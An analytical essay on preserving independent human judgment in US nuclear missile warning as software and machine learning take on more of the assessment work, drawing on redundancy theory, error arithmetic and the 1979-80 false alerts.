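# Keeping independent human judgment in nuclear warning and assessment as automation grows

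## How does a missile warning become an assessment, and who judges it?

A nuclear early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that a state uses to find out whether missiles are flying toward it and to warn its leaders in time to act. In the United States, it is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, cite an estimate that NC3 has more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

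Strategic warning is notice that an attack may be coming. It rests mostly on intelligence and arrives hours, days or longer ahead. Tactical warning is notice that missiles have already been launched, which leaves only minutes to respond. The next step is attack assessment, which means judging whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading. An assessment can be wrong by reporting an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or by failing to report a real one (a miss). Because US presidents have kept the option of launch on warning (firing before enemy warheads land), a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

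Software has helped assess missile warnings for decades, and its share of the work is growing. The organizational problem is how to keep several people judging the evidence independently, so that one faulty program or mistaken officer cannot determine the assessment alone.

### The steps of a US warning

The most detailed public description of the American procedure is a 111-page instruction issued in September 2011 by US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018. Its director goes through the text point by point in Hayes (2026), *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* ("NUDET" means nuclear detonation). STRATCOM may have replaced the instruction since then, and some equipment and unit names have changed, but Hayes considers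 the basic design still current.

The first step is to distinguish a missile launch or a nuclear explosion from background noise such as the aurora, solar glare and interference. Infrared satellites usually do this first, because a rising missile's exhaust is hot enough to show from orbit. The Space Force retired the last two satellites of its oldest series, the Defense Support Program, in September 2026, as Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. The newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) continues this work, and crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado process its data. Ground radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland, England and elsewhere detect the missiles later, once they have climbed into view. The satellite and radar crews belong to the same Space Force unit, Mission Delta 4.

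The next step, discrimination, separates launches that threaten the United States or its allies from those that do not. Many launches are tests, space launches or missiles fired in other countries' wars. Operators and software check each object's launch point and direction. STRATCOM's "missile threat" category covers anything that could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces, allies or national security interests. Planned American and Canadian launches have a separate category.

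Then the crews notify the command centers by data link and voice. The main recipients are the Missile Warning Center in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado; the command center of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

People make some of the judgments in these steps long before any launch. In the instruction, STRATCOM acknowledges that every step involves a tradeoff between the ability to do its job and the rate of "anomalous" reports, that the balance is adjustable, and that such reports can never be eliminated. Someone therefore has to choose the balance. For short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders chose speed. Under a policy called "assured" warning, they accept more false reports to get warnings earlier. For an attack on North America, warning must instead be "unambiguous". Hayes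 doubts that anyone can meet that standard, because real data normally arrive degraded, and thinks that designing procedures around it is likely to mislead.

NORAD is responsible for assessing an attack on North America. The Missile and Space Domain, a section of its command center, correlates the incoming reports, works out the characteristics of the attack and makes a recommendation. NORAD's commander then judges whether the event threatens North America and warns the U.S. and Canadian governments. Space Operations Command's *Mission Directive 400* (2022), which sets out the duties of the warning crews, states that neither satellite warning nor radar data alone can provide unambiguous strategic warning. Dual phenomenology addresses this by confirming an attack with two types of sensor that detect different physical effects, usually infrared heat and radar reflection.

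Meanwhile, telephone conferences bring in more senior people as an event looks more serious. During the Cold War, duty officers at the main command posts held a missile display conference for routine events. A threat assessment conference added senior commanders, and a missile attack conference would have added the president. Hayes, using a 1985 thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, reports that the number of routine conferences more than doubled between the late 1970s and early 1980s, and that the number held to evaluate a possible threat rose fourfold. Only six events led to a threat assessment conference, including the false alerts of 1979 and 1980. The 2011 instruction has a National Event conference and a National Threat conference. No comparable figures for recent years are public.

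Regional launches follow a quicker routine. The first unit to detect one opens a conference call, reads out a launch report in fixed words and names the country of origin. The Missile Warning Center hears the report at the same time as the forces at risk, and only then determines whether the event is real and gives everyone a summary. A unit that sends a false report must cancel it at once, but STRATCOM calls failing to send a valid one a "mission failure". This gives crews some reason to report when in doubt.

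### What software does now, and what the Pentagon has planned

In today's semi-automated warning systems, machines detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the data and assess the threat (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). The automated part keeps growing. In September 2025, a squadron at Buckley accepted new software for processing satellite data, and Space Operations Command describes the software as faster, more accurate and more automated.

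A more telling case is a project to remove false tracks with machine learning. Sodders (2023) explains in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that the Space Force wants it because its personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Those figures imply five or six real events a month, which is hard to reconcile with the six to 20 missiles that Hayes cites for one quiet shift at Buckley, so the two counts must cover different things. It still seems safe to conclude that false tracks far outnumber missiles and that crews spend much of their time dismissing them.

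The software compares dozens of features of each track, such as speed, motion and altitude, with records of past events. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it cut the false ones by 80 percent and discarded no real event. Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in the set, so it is hard to tell how low the true miss rate is. Zero misses among 100 real tracks would be consistent with a rate of about 3 percent, while zero among 50,000 would put it below one in 10,000. The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations in early 2025, but it is unclear from public sources whether crews now use it.

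The software's backers have described it in two ways, and the difference affects who judges a warning. According to Sodders, it is meant to reduce the number of false events that reach operators. Anita McCorvey, who led the winning team, wanted to cut what operators must read and evaluate "so that all they have to do is make the final decision". John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which is developing the software, told C4ISRNET that it would mark a doubtful track but still show it to the operator. A person could then overrule the software. If the software instead removed the track from the screen, nobody at the console would know there was anything to overrule. Stengel added that developers must put new foreign weapons into the training data as they appear, which suggests that the software is most likely to wrongly dismiss a missile of a kind not yet included.

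The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, has asked companies for software to combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. Its solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, closed on September 24, 2026, and called for results within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two. DIU also asked for confidence scores, visible reasoning and a record of where each piece of data came from, which would help a person check the results. The alerts should be able to feed "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". An analyst in the loop acts on each alert, a human on the loop supervises and can step in, and an automated workflow requires neither.

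DIU did not mention nuclear warning in the solicitation, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the project as help for overworked missile-defense crews. But early-warning radars serve both missile defense and nuclear warning, so a tool built for one task would be closely connected to the other.

In his 2025 statement to Congress, STRATCOM's commander, General Anthony Cotton, called AI "central" to modernizing NC3, Saltini and colleagues report. He meant using AI to collect and process data, speed up sharing with allies and support decisions, with human judgment as the final authority on nuclear use.

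Observers disagree about how far AI has entered NC3. In July 2025, Saltini and colleagues thought that advanced AI was very probably being integrated into it. Two months later Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. His view carries some weight because he is a retired lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's first AI center. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work on the cybersecurity of NC3 continued. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as NC3. SBIRS is a main source of nuclear warning, so a learned filter on its tracks is AI in NC3 by any broad definition, even though it is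 far removed from a launch order.

### What the promises of human control cover

The US government has repeatedly promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but the promises differ in scope. The broadest is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. It commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States made a similar pledge that year in a paper for the United Nations. The review's word "informing" matters because an attack assessment informs a president's decision but does not execute it. However, the review does not define a critical action or specify how many people must be in the loop or what they must be able to see, so an officer who approves a software-generated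 alert in two seconds might satisfy the commitment.

Most later texts are narrower. Shanahan points out that a draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI included the "critical to informing" language, but that the published version omits it and every other reference to nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not binding and covers only that decision.

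Congress has moved in the same direction. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. That principle protects the execution of an order, but there is no comparable protection for the evidence behind it. The fiscal 2026 act has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

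By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, but neither was law yet (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the Senate bill to keep humans in authority over the use of lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Because that provision concerns who may use force, it would not cover the crew at Buckley deciding whether a hot spot is a missile.

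Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command and control from NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications). Nuclear command and control is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, which includes monitoring the situation and planning as well as deciding. NC3 is the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people through which the president exercises that authority. A much larger set of intelligence systems, conventional sensors and data networks belongs to neither category, but the information they produce is used in nuclear decisions. Shanahan considers it fairly easy to ban AI from launch authority. He sees a harder problem in the possibility that leaders may not know AI has shaped the information they receive, and may have no time to ask in a crisis.

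A president can therefore have complete control over the decision but very little over the evidence. The warning chain provides more chances to catch a false alarm than a missed attack. When a crew or a program wrongly reports an attack, the Missile Warning Center, NORAD and the members of each conference all get a chance to catch the mistake. If the crew or program wrongly dismisses a real attack, nobody passes on the track and no conference meets to discuss it. Senior leaders then have nothing to judge unless another sensor picks up the missile later.

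All of this describes the United States, and even there the main source is fifteen years old and partly redacted. Far less is public about other countries. Saltini and colleagues describe their systems only in outline: Russia has a large system inherited from the Cold War, China has a simpler and newer network, and India and Pakistan have more centralized command. They do not say who on a Russian or Chinese warning shift may call an alarm false, or whom that person must persuade. Hayes finds that the United States shares little vocabulary on early warning with its adversaries, or in many respects even with its allies, and urges nuclear states to begin exchanging their procedures.

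### When is judgment dispersed?

An organization can assign many people to assess a warning and still have only one independent judgment. Judgment is dispersed when three conditions are met. Separate people must reach their own conclusions. They must have separate evidence, or at least separate access to the raw data, so that a single error does not mislead all of them. And each must be able to affect the outcome by stopping a report, forcing a delay or presenting a contrary view to the person who decides.

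Several existing US safeguards do worse on these tests than their names suggest. Under "two action release", the same operator in the regional warning system has to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a missile report goes out. This guards against accidental release but not against a mistaken belief, and the site commander may drop the second action in a crisis. STRATCOM has authority to take over an assessment, but the wording Hayes quotes allows this only when the responsible command is "unable" to make it. Hayes suggests this authority might override a mistake made at regional level, but under that wording a command that is working normally and is wrong would remain responsible for the assessment.

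The conferences allow more independent judgment because they bring together people from different commands who can speak up. But if everyone is looking at the same correlated message from the same software, they are not working from separate evidence.

Automation bias also weakens the first test. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to overlook what the machine did not flag. Shanahan expects it to be strongest in a crisis, when time is short, the data are ambiguous and the stress is extreme. If two officers both defer to the same program, they add very little judgment of their own to its answer.

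Four measures might keep judgment dispersed as automation grows:

- A parallel cell is a team that assesses the same question separately from another team and reports its own conclusion.
- A dissent channel is a formal route by which staff can send a disagreement past their immediate superiors, with protection from reprisal.
- Re-derivation means that people reach a key judgment again from the underlying data, without starting from the machine's answer.
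- A staffing floor is a binding minimum number of qualified people who must be on duty, whatever the budget or the software might seem to allow.

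## How much does an added human judge reduce error?

Each of these measures adds a human judge to the warning chain or protects one already there. How much that helps depends on how the organization combines the judges' answers and how often the judges make the same mistake.

### Three rules for combining judges

Suppose a judge must decide whether an ambiguous event is an attack. The judge raises a false alarm on 5 percent of harmless events and misses 5 percent of real attacks (both rates are invented). A second judge has the same error rates, and the two err independently, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make the other more likely to err.

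If the alarm goes out only when both judges report an attack, a false alarm requires both to be wrong at once, so the false-alarm rate falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. But either judge can now block a true alarm. Both will recognize a real attack only 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent, of the time, so the miss rate nearly doubles to 9.75 percent. If one judge's report is enough, the rates swap to 9.75 percent false alarms and 0.25 percent misses, so neither rule reduces both errors.

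A third judge makes that possible. When the majority decides, the group errs only if at least two of the three judges do. If each judge's error rate is p, the chance of that is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.7 percent for false alarms and the same for misses. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed majority voting in 1956 as a way to build a dependable computer from unreliable vacuum tubes, as Downer (2009) recounts in *When Failure is an Option*. Several identical machines would receive the same data, and the answer most of them gave would count as true.

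Majority voting helps only if each judge is right more often than wrong. If an event is so strange that each judge has a 60 percent chance of misreading it, a majority of three will misread it 65 percent of the time.

American procedures mix these rules. The regional routine is close to letting any one judge raise the alarm, while the layered review of a possible attack on North America is closer to requiring all judges to agree.

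### When judges make the same mistake

All these figures assume independence, and two people with the same training looking at the same screen are unlikely to have it. The correlation coefficient, ρ (rho), measures how closely their errors go together. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the judges always err together. The chance that both err is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The formula follows if the second judge copies the first on a fraction ρ of events and judges independently on the rest. Both err with probability p when the second judge copies and p² otherwise, so the overall probability that both err is ρp + (1 − ρ)p², which is the same formula rearranged. At ρ = 0.5, joint false alarms rise from 0.25 percent to about 2.6 percent. The second judge then cuts the false-alarm rate roughly in half, while an independent one would cut it by a factor of 20.

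| Rule | False alarms, independent | Misses, independent | False alarms, ρ = 0.5 | Misses, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Two judges, both must call an attack | 0.25% | 9.75% | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| Two judges, either is enough | 9.75% | 0.25% | 7.4% | 2.6% |
| Three judges, majority | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The correlated figures for the majority assume that all three judges share one answer on half of events, as they might if they all deferred to the same program. Adding judges would then reduce error very little. A majority vote of five would still be wrong about 2.6 percent of the time, and no number of judges could bring the error rate below 2.5 percent.

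Engineers have learned from accidents that redundant parts can fail together. In 1996 the guidance computer of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too big for it to handle and shut down. Its identical backup did the same a few milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up. Human error can also make separate parts fail together. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 on which multiple engines failed because the same personnel had serviced all three and left the seals off the oil lines of each. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft across wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on different engines.

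Using different designs or different teams reduces correlation but does not remove it. In experiments that Downer cites, diverse designs were safer than identical copies but less safe than independent parts would have been. Designers from similar professional backgrounds tend to reach similar solutions and share ideas of what counts as normal. Before 1982, the aviation industry considered the failure of all four engines on a Boeing 747 so improbable that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. That year, a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash and lost all four. A second pilot with the same training would have been a poor check on a first pilot who dismissed the signs of engine failure.

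Medication checks give a rough measure of how much a second person reduces error in practice. A survey article, *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, cites a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications when one person checked and 2.12 when two did. If two nurses each erred independently at the single-check rate, together they would have let through about 0.009 errors per 1,000. The actual result corresponds to a correlation between their errors (ρ) of about 0.7. This calculation assumes that the second nurse checks as carefully as the first, which may not be true.

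### What an alarm is worth when attacks are rare

Harmless events vastly outnumber nuclear attacks, so even good judges will raise mostly false alarms. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the alarm's probability in a real attack to its probability when there is no attack.

When one judge reports an attack, the odds that it is real are multiplied by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. If two independent judges both report an attack, the odds are multiplied by 19 × 19, or 361. With ρ = 0.5, both judges report an attack in 92.6 percent of real attacks and 2.6 percent of harmless events, so the multiplier is only about 35. Treating the correlated pair as independent therefore overstates the evidence about tenfold.

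In calm times this may do little harm. Suppose the odds that an ambiguous event is an attack are one in a million. They rise to about 1 in 53,000 after one alarm, 1 in 28,000 after two correlated alarms, and 1 in 2,800 after two independent alarms, so an attack remains very unlikely in every case. Five independent judges would all have to call the event an attack before an attack was more likely than not, and a rule requiring all five to agree would miss 23 percent of real attacks.

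Wrongly assuming that judges are independent is much more dangerous in a crisis. Suppose strategic warning has led a commander to put the chance of attack at 1 percent. One judge's alarm raises it to 16 percent. Two independent alarms raise it to 78 percent, but two correlated ones raise it to only 26 percent. A commander who mistook correlated alarms for independent ones would think an attack probable when the odds were still nearly three to one against it.

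The same arithmetic is a reason to report disagreement. If two of three judges call an attack and the third does not, the dissent cancels one of the alarms and the multiplier returns to 19. If all three independently call an attack, the multiplier is 6,859. A commander who hears only that "the majority assesses an attack" cannot tell which of these has happened.

### Redundancy in organizations

The political scientist Martin Landau applied redundancy theory from engineering to government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). The article opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder, because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau thought that overlapping offices could protect a government in the same way. His central claim was that an organization can be more reliable than any of its parts, because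 the probability of failure falls exponentially as redundancy increases. The defense procurement blog Acquisition Talk reprinted the passage containing this claim in *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022).

That claim fits a part that either works or fails, but a judge can fail in two opposite ways, by accepting a bad option or by rejecting a good one. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) centers on these two errors. It compares hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level (the "both must agree" rule), with polyarchies, where any one unit can approve it (the "either is enough" rule). A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones, and a polyarchy does the opposite.

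Their later article, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), works out how large a committee should be and how much consensus it should require, given the cost of each further evaluation. No single answer is best in every case, as the two-judge example shows. Requiring a second, independent judge to agree lowers the false-alarm rate by 4.75 percentage points and raises the miss rate by the same amount. If the odds of an attack are one in a million, the requirement is worthwhile unless a miss is at least a million times as bad as a false alarm. At a 1 percent chance of attack, that threshold falls to 99 times. How bad a miss would be depends largely on whether the country could still retaliate after the attack.

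The exponential gains also have a cost. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) discusses a theorem under which unreliable components can form a completely reliable system, but only if there are infinitely many of them, which to an economist means infinite cost.

Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993) builds on Landau's work and asks how far NASA's organization contributed to the loss of the shuttle in 1986. NASA could err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by holding back a safe one. A series of offices that can each stop a launch protects against the first error, while parallel offices that can each clear a launch protect against the second. So an added reviewer reduces only the kind of error they have the power to stop. In the US warning chain, that is usually the false alarm, because dismissed tracks aren't passed on to later reviewers.

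### Can an extra judge make things worse?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that redundancy could make some technologies safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that small failures can interact in ways that no designer foresaw and defeat the safeguards. If the system is also "tightly coupled", so that one failure quickly sets off the next, the result can be a disaster. Perrow called such accidents normal because the potential for them is built into the system. Nuclear warning plausibly fits this description, because it connects many sensors and computers and leaves only minutes to sort out a confusing signal.

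Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied this theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guards at nuclear sites, he argued that adding protection can increase the risk it is meant to reduce.

An added part can itself cause an accident. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. Going from two engines to four almost eliminates the risk of losing all power but nearly doubles the risk of an explosion, so the total chance of disaster rises from 2.8 to 3.9 percent. Likewise, every sensor or console that can raise an alarm by itself is another possible source of false alarms. Downer notes Sagan's finding that false indications from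 safety devices and backup systems in the American warning network had nearly triggered nuclear war.

Redundancy can also hide faults. In 1995, US regulators warned that a rarely used reserve part in the Boeing 737's rudder control could fail unnoticed, leaving the plane one more failure from disaster for long periods. A human reviewer who almost always agrees with the first judge poses a similar problem, because the record looks the same whether the reviewer checks carefully or not at all.

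People, unlike engines, also know that they have a backup. Sagan calls the result "social shirking," in which each person does less because they expect someone else to catch the problem. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026), a systematic review, cites research in which nurses treated the second check as a routine, spread responsibility between the two checkers, or hesitated to question a senior colleague's work. Suppose that each judge, knowing about the other, becomes less careful and raises false alarms on 10 percent of harmless events instead of 5. At ρ = 0.5, both would then raise a false alarm on 5.5 percent of harmless events, compared with 5 percent for one careful judge working alone.

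Sagan's numbers depend heavily on how much guards shirk, which is an open question. His model starts with a guard who is 75 percent effective and subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each one added. If the defense fails only when every guard fails, two guards are best, at 84 percent, and six are useless. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) changes one assumption, multiplying every guard's effectiveness by a fixed factor for each one added. With a factor of 0.85, combined effectiveness peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and then declines slowly. With a factor of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100 percent. Bunn found no public data that could settle which assumption is right. Adding people can also make each of them more effective, for instance by providing enough staff to require that nobody performs a critical task alone.

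Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. In the model, adding guards could reduce security because of a common-mode failure, represented by guards who secretly work for the attackers. Guards who shirked wasted effort and made that failure worse. The model starts from Sagan's hypotheses and has no data on real guards, so it shows that the mechanisms could work this way but not how often they do.

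The more optimistic side of the debate began in the mid-1980s with a Berkeley group that studied "high reliability organizations", which run dangerous operations with very few serious accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied flight operations on aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), where they identified redundancy as a key strategy and criticized managers who cut it for efficiency. Their reply to the charge of shirking is essentially that a good organization does more than duplicate jobs. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay that draws on Sagan's account of the theory, lists the other ingredients: leaders who put safety first, authority for the people closest to a problem, continuous training, and learning from near misses. Roberts also stresses mindset and culture alongside redundancy in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*.

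The evidence for this reply is weaker than it may appear. Bourrier (2011) points out that the researchers decided in advance which organizations counted as highly reliable, and that both schools meant their theories for a narrow range of cases. Studying successful organizations can reveal what they have in common, but showing that redundancy made them successful requires comparing them with similar organizations that failed. The Cold War record does not settle the question either. In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan concluded that the nuclear commands had done worse than people knew but better than anyone should have expected.

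Carrier crews also get far more feedback than warning crews. They launch and recover aircraft constantly, and a mistake on deck soon becomes obvious. A warning crew regularly finds out that an alarm was false but almost never faces a real attack, so it learns much less from experience about misses. Exercises could fill part of this gap. Bunn proposed using mock attacks to measure how guards' performance changes with their number, and a warning center could do the same by feeding simulated attacks and false tracks to one judge, then to two. Bunn also cautioned that people who know they are in an exercise are less likely to leave the work to someone else, which would apply here too.

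## What does confirmation by two kinds of sensor protect against?

For decades, the American warning system has relied on dual phenomenology, which means checking for an attack with two kinds of sensor that respond to different physical effects. Two such sensors are less likely to give the same false reading than two people watching the same screen, who tend to make the same mistakes. Dual phenomenology protects well against natural events that resemble a missile on one type of sensor. It protects less well against faults in the computers that handle both sensors' data, and it can't show why someone launched a real rocket.

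### Heat first, then the missile itself

In 1970, the United States began deploying Defense Support Program satellites to watch for missile exhaust from geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Each satellite spun once every ten seconds to sweep its telescope across the Earth, according to the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT in Russia. Computers compared each hot spot with the signatures of earlier launches. A few minutes after launch, the missile's motor burns out and the satellite can no longer track it. Radar can track the missile as it coasts, but only after it rises above the radar's horizon.

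Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated a series of false alarms at the request of the chairman of the Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes the sequence they expected in a Soviet attack. Satellites would report first, shortly after launch. Coastal radars would pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the northern radars would pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes later. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of one and the northern radars about 15. Waiting for radar could therefore use up between a third and half of the flight.

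Each type of sensor has its own false alarms. Some things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat that resembles a missile's exhaust, and a satellite sensitive enough to detect every launch will also detect many of these. Radars can mistake other objects for missiles. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. On October 3, 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon tracked an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as an incoming submarine-launched missile. No rocket motor was burning in either case, so an infrared satellite would have had no launch to confirm.

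A second sensor helps only if someone can consult it in the few minutes available. The 1979 report still reached the White House staff. At four in the morning, the Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

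The second sensor also has to cover the same area as the first. In the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyzed, STRATCOM rates its infrared and radar systems separately by the share of a threat area each covers. A system is green if it covers at least 75 percent, yellow if it covers at least 25 percent, and red if it covers less. Both systems could therefore be green even if their coverage overlapped in only half the area.

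For regional warning, STRATCOM wants "stereo" coverage, in which two satellites view the same exhaust plume from different angles. This locates the missile more accurately and can help identify a false signal from sunlight glinting toward only one satellite. But both satellites detect heat, so a source hot enough to cause a false detection on one may do the same on the other. Regional crews, who put speed first, press the release button twice without consulting a second sensor.

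The regional and nuclear warning systems are formally separate, but both rely on the same satellites and the same ground station at Buckley, which sends data for each over a different network. A fault in the satellites or the station could therefore mislead regional commanders and NORAD at the same time.

### The false alerts of 1979 and 1980

Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences that the command posts held to sort out doubtful signals. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine missile display conferences and 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 and 69, respectively. Routine conferences rose from about four a day to about twelve. Hart and Goldwater list four events in 1979 and 1980 that led to a threat assessment conference, the level that brings in senior commanders.

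| Date | What set it off | Where the problem arose |
|---|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | A falling rocket body looked like a submarine missile | One radar |
| November 9, 1979 | Simulated attack data entered the live system | NORAD's computers |
| March 15, 1980 | One of four Soviet training missiles had an unusual predicted path | No fault: the missiles were real |
| June 3, 1980 | A chip failed in a communications computer | Messages leaving NORAD |

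A second type of sensor is designed to catch only the first of these. The two most serious alarms began in equipment downstream of the sensors, and officers recognized them as false because they could view the sensor data without using that equipment.

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Early press reports said someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that explanation. The National Security Archive reports instead that software for testing NORAD's computers with a simulated attack had somehow fed the live display, and that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody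 could reproduce the exact failure.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode in a memo to Carter, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that data directly from the sensors did not match the attack shown on NORAD's display. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine-launched missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began.

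By then the alarm had led NORAD to launch ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Accounts conflict on whether nuclear forces went on alert. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, while Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown's memo is the better evidence because it was written within two weeks of the event, though he also had reason to reassure the president.

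According to a memoir by Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball dates them to June 3, 1980.

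The June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m., when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, because bombers have only minutes to escape an attack. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Soon afterward the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

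Hart and Goldwater report that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false, based on three observations:

- The sensors themselves had detected no missiles. All the warnings came over the circuit from NORAD.
- The numbers on the display changed in no logical order. A real attack would have unfolded in a recognizable sequence.
- Different command posts saw significantly different attacks, although they should all have had the same data.

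The fault was in a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The failed chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, and differently for each command post. If every command post had received the same plausible sequence, only the first observation would have revealed the error.

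Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack appeared again. Bomber crews started their engines a second time. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, counts this as a fifth threat assessment conference. But *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written the same day as the alarm, says officers handled it without convening one, which fits Hart and Goldwater's count of four.

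### How close was it, and what changed?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at each step. However, Charles Bowsher, who headed GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgments are compatible, since starting a bomber's engines is far short of launching a missile but is still a reaction to an attack that did not exist.

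Scott Sagan's objection is harder to answer. As the National Security Archive summarizes it, officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been worse. SAC officers dismissed the alarm largely because the sensors showed nothing. During real Soviet tests, the sensors would have shown launches, and the officers would have had minutes to work out whether those launches matched the attack in NORAD's false warning.

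Hart and Goldwater also raised the opposite danger, that crews might miss a real attack that began while they were looking for the source of false data. They found an "air of confusion" even after everyone agreed that the June data were wrong. Nobody knows from experience whether crews would recognize an attack in those conditions, but the risk is a reason to have one group trace the fault while another keeps watching the sensors.

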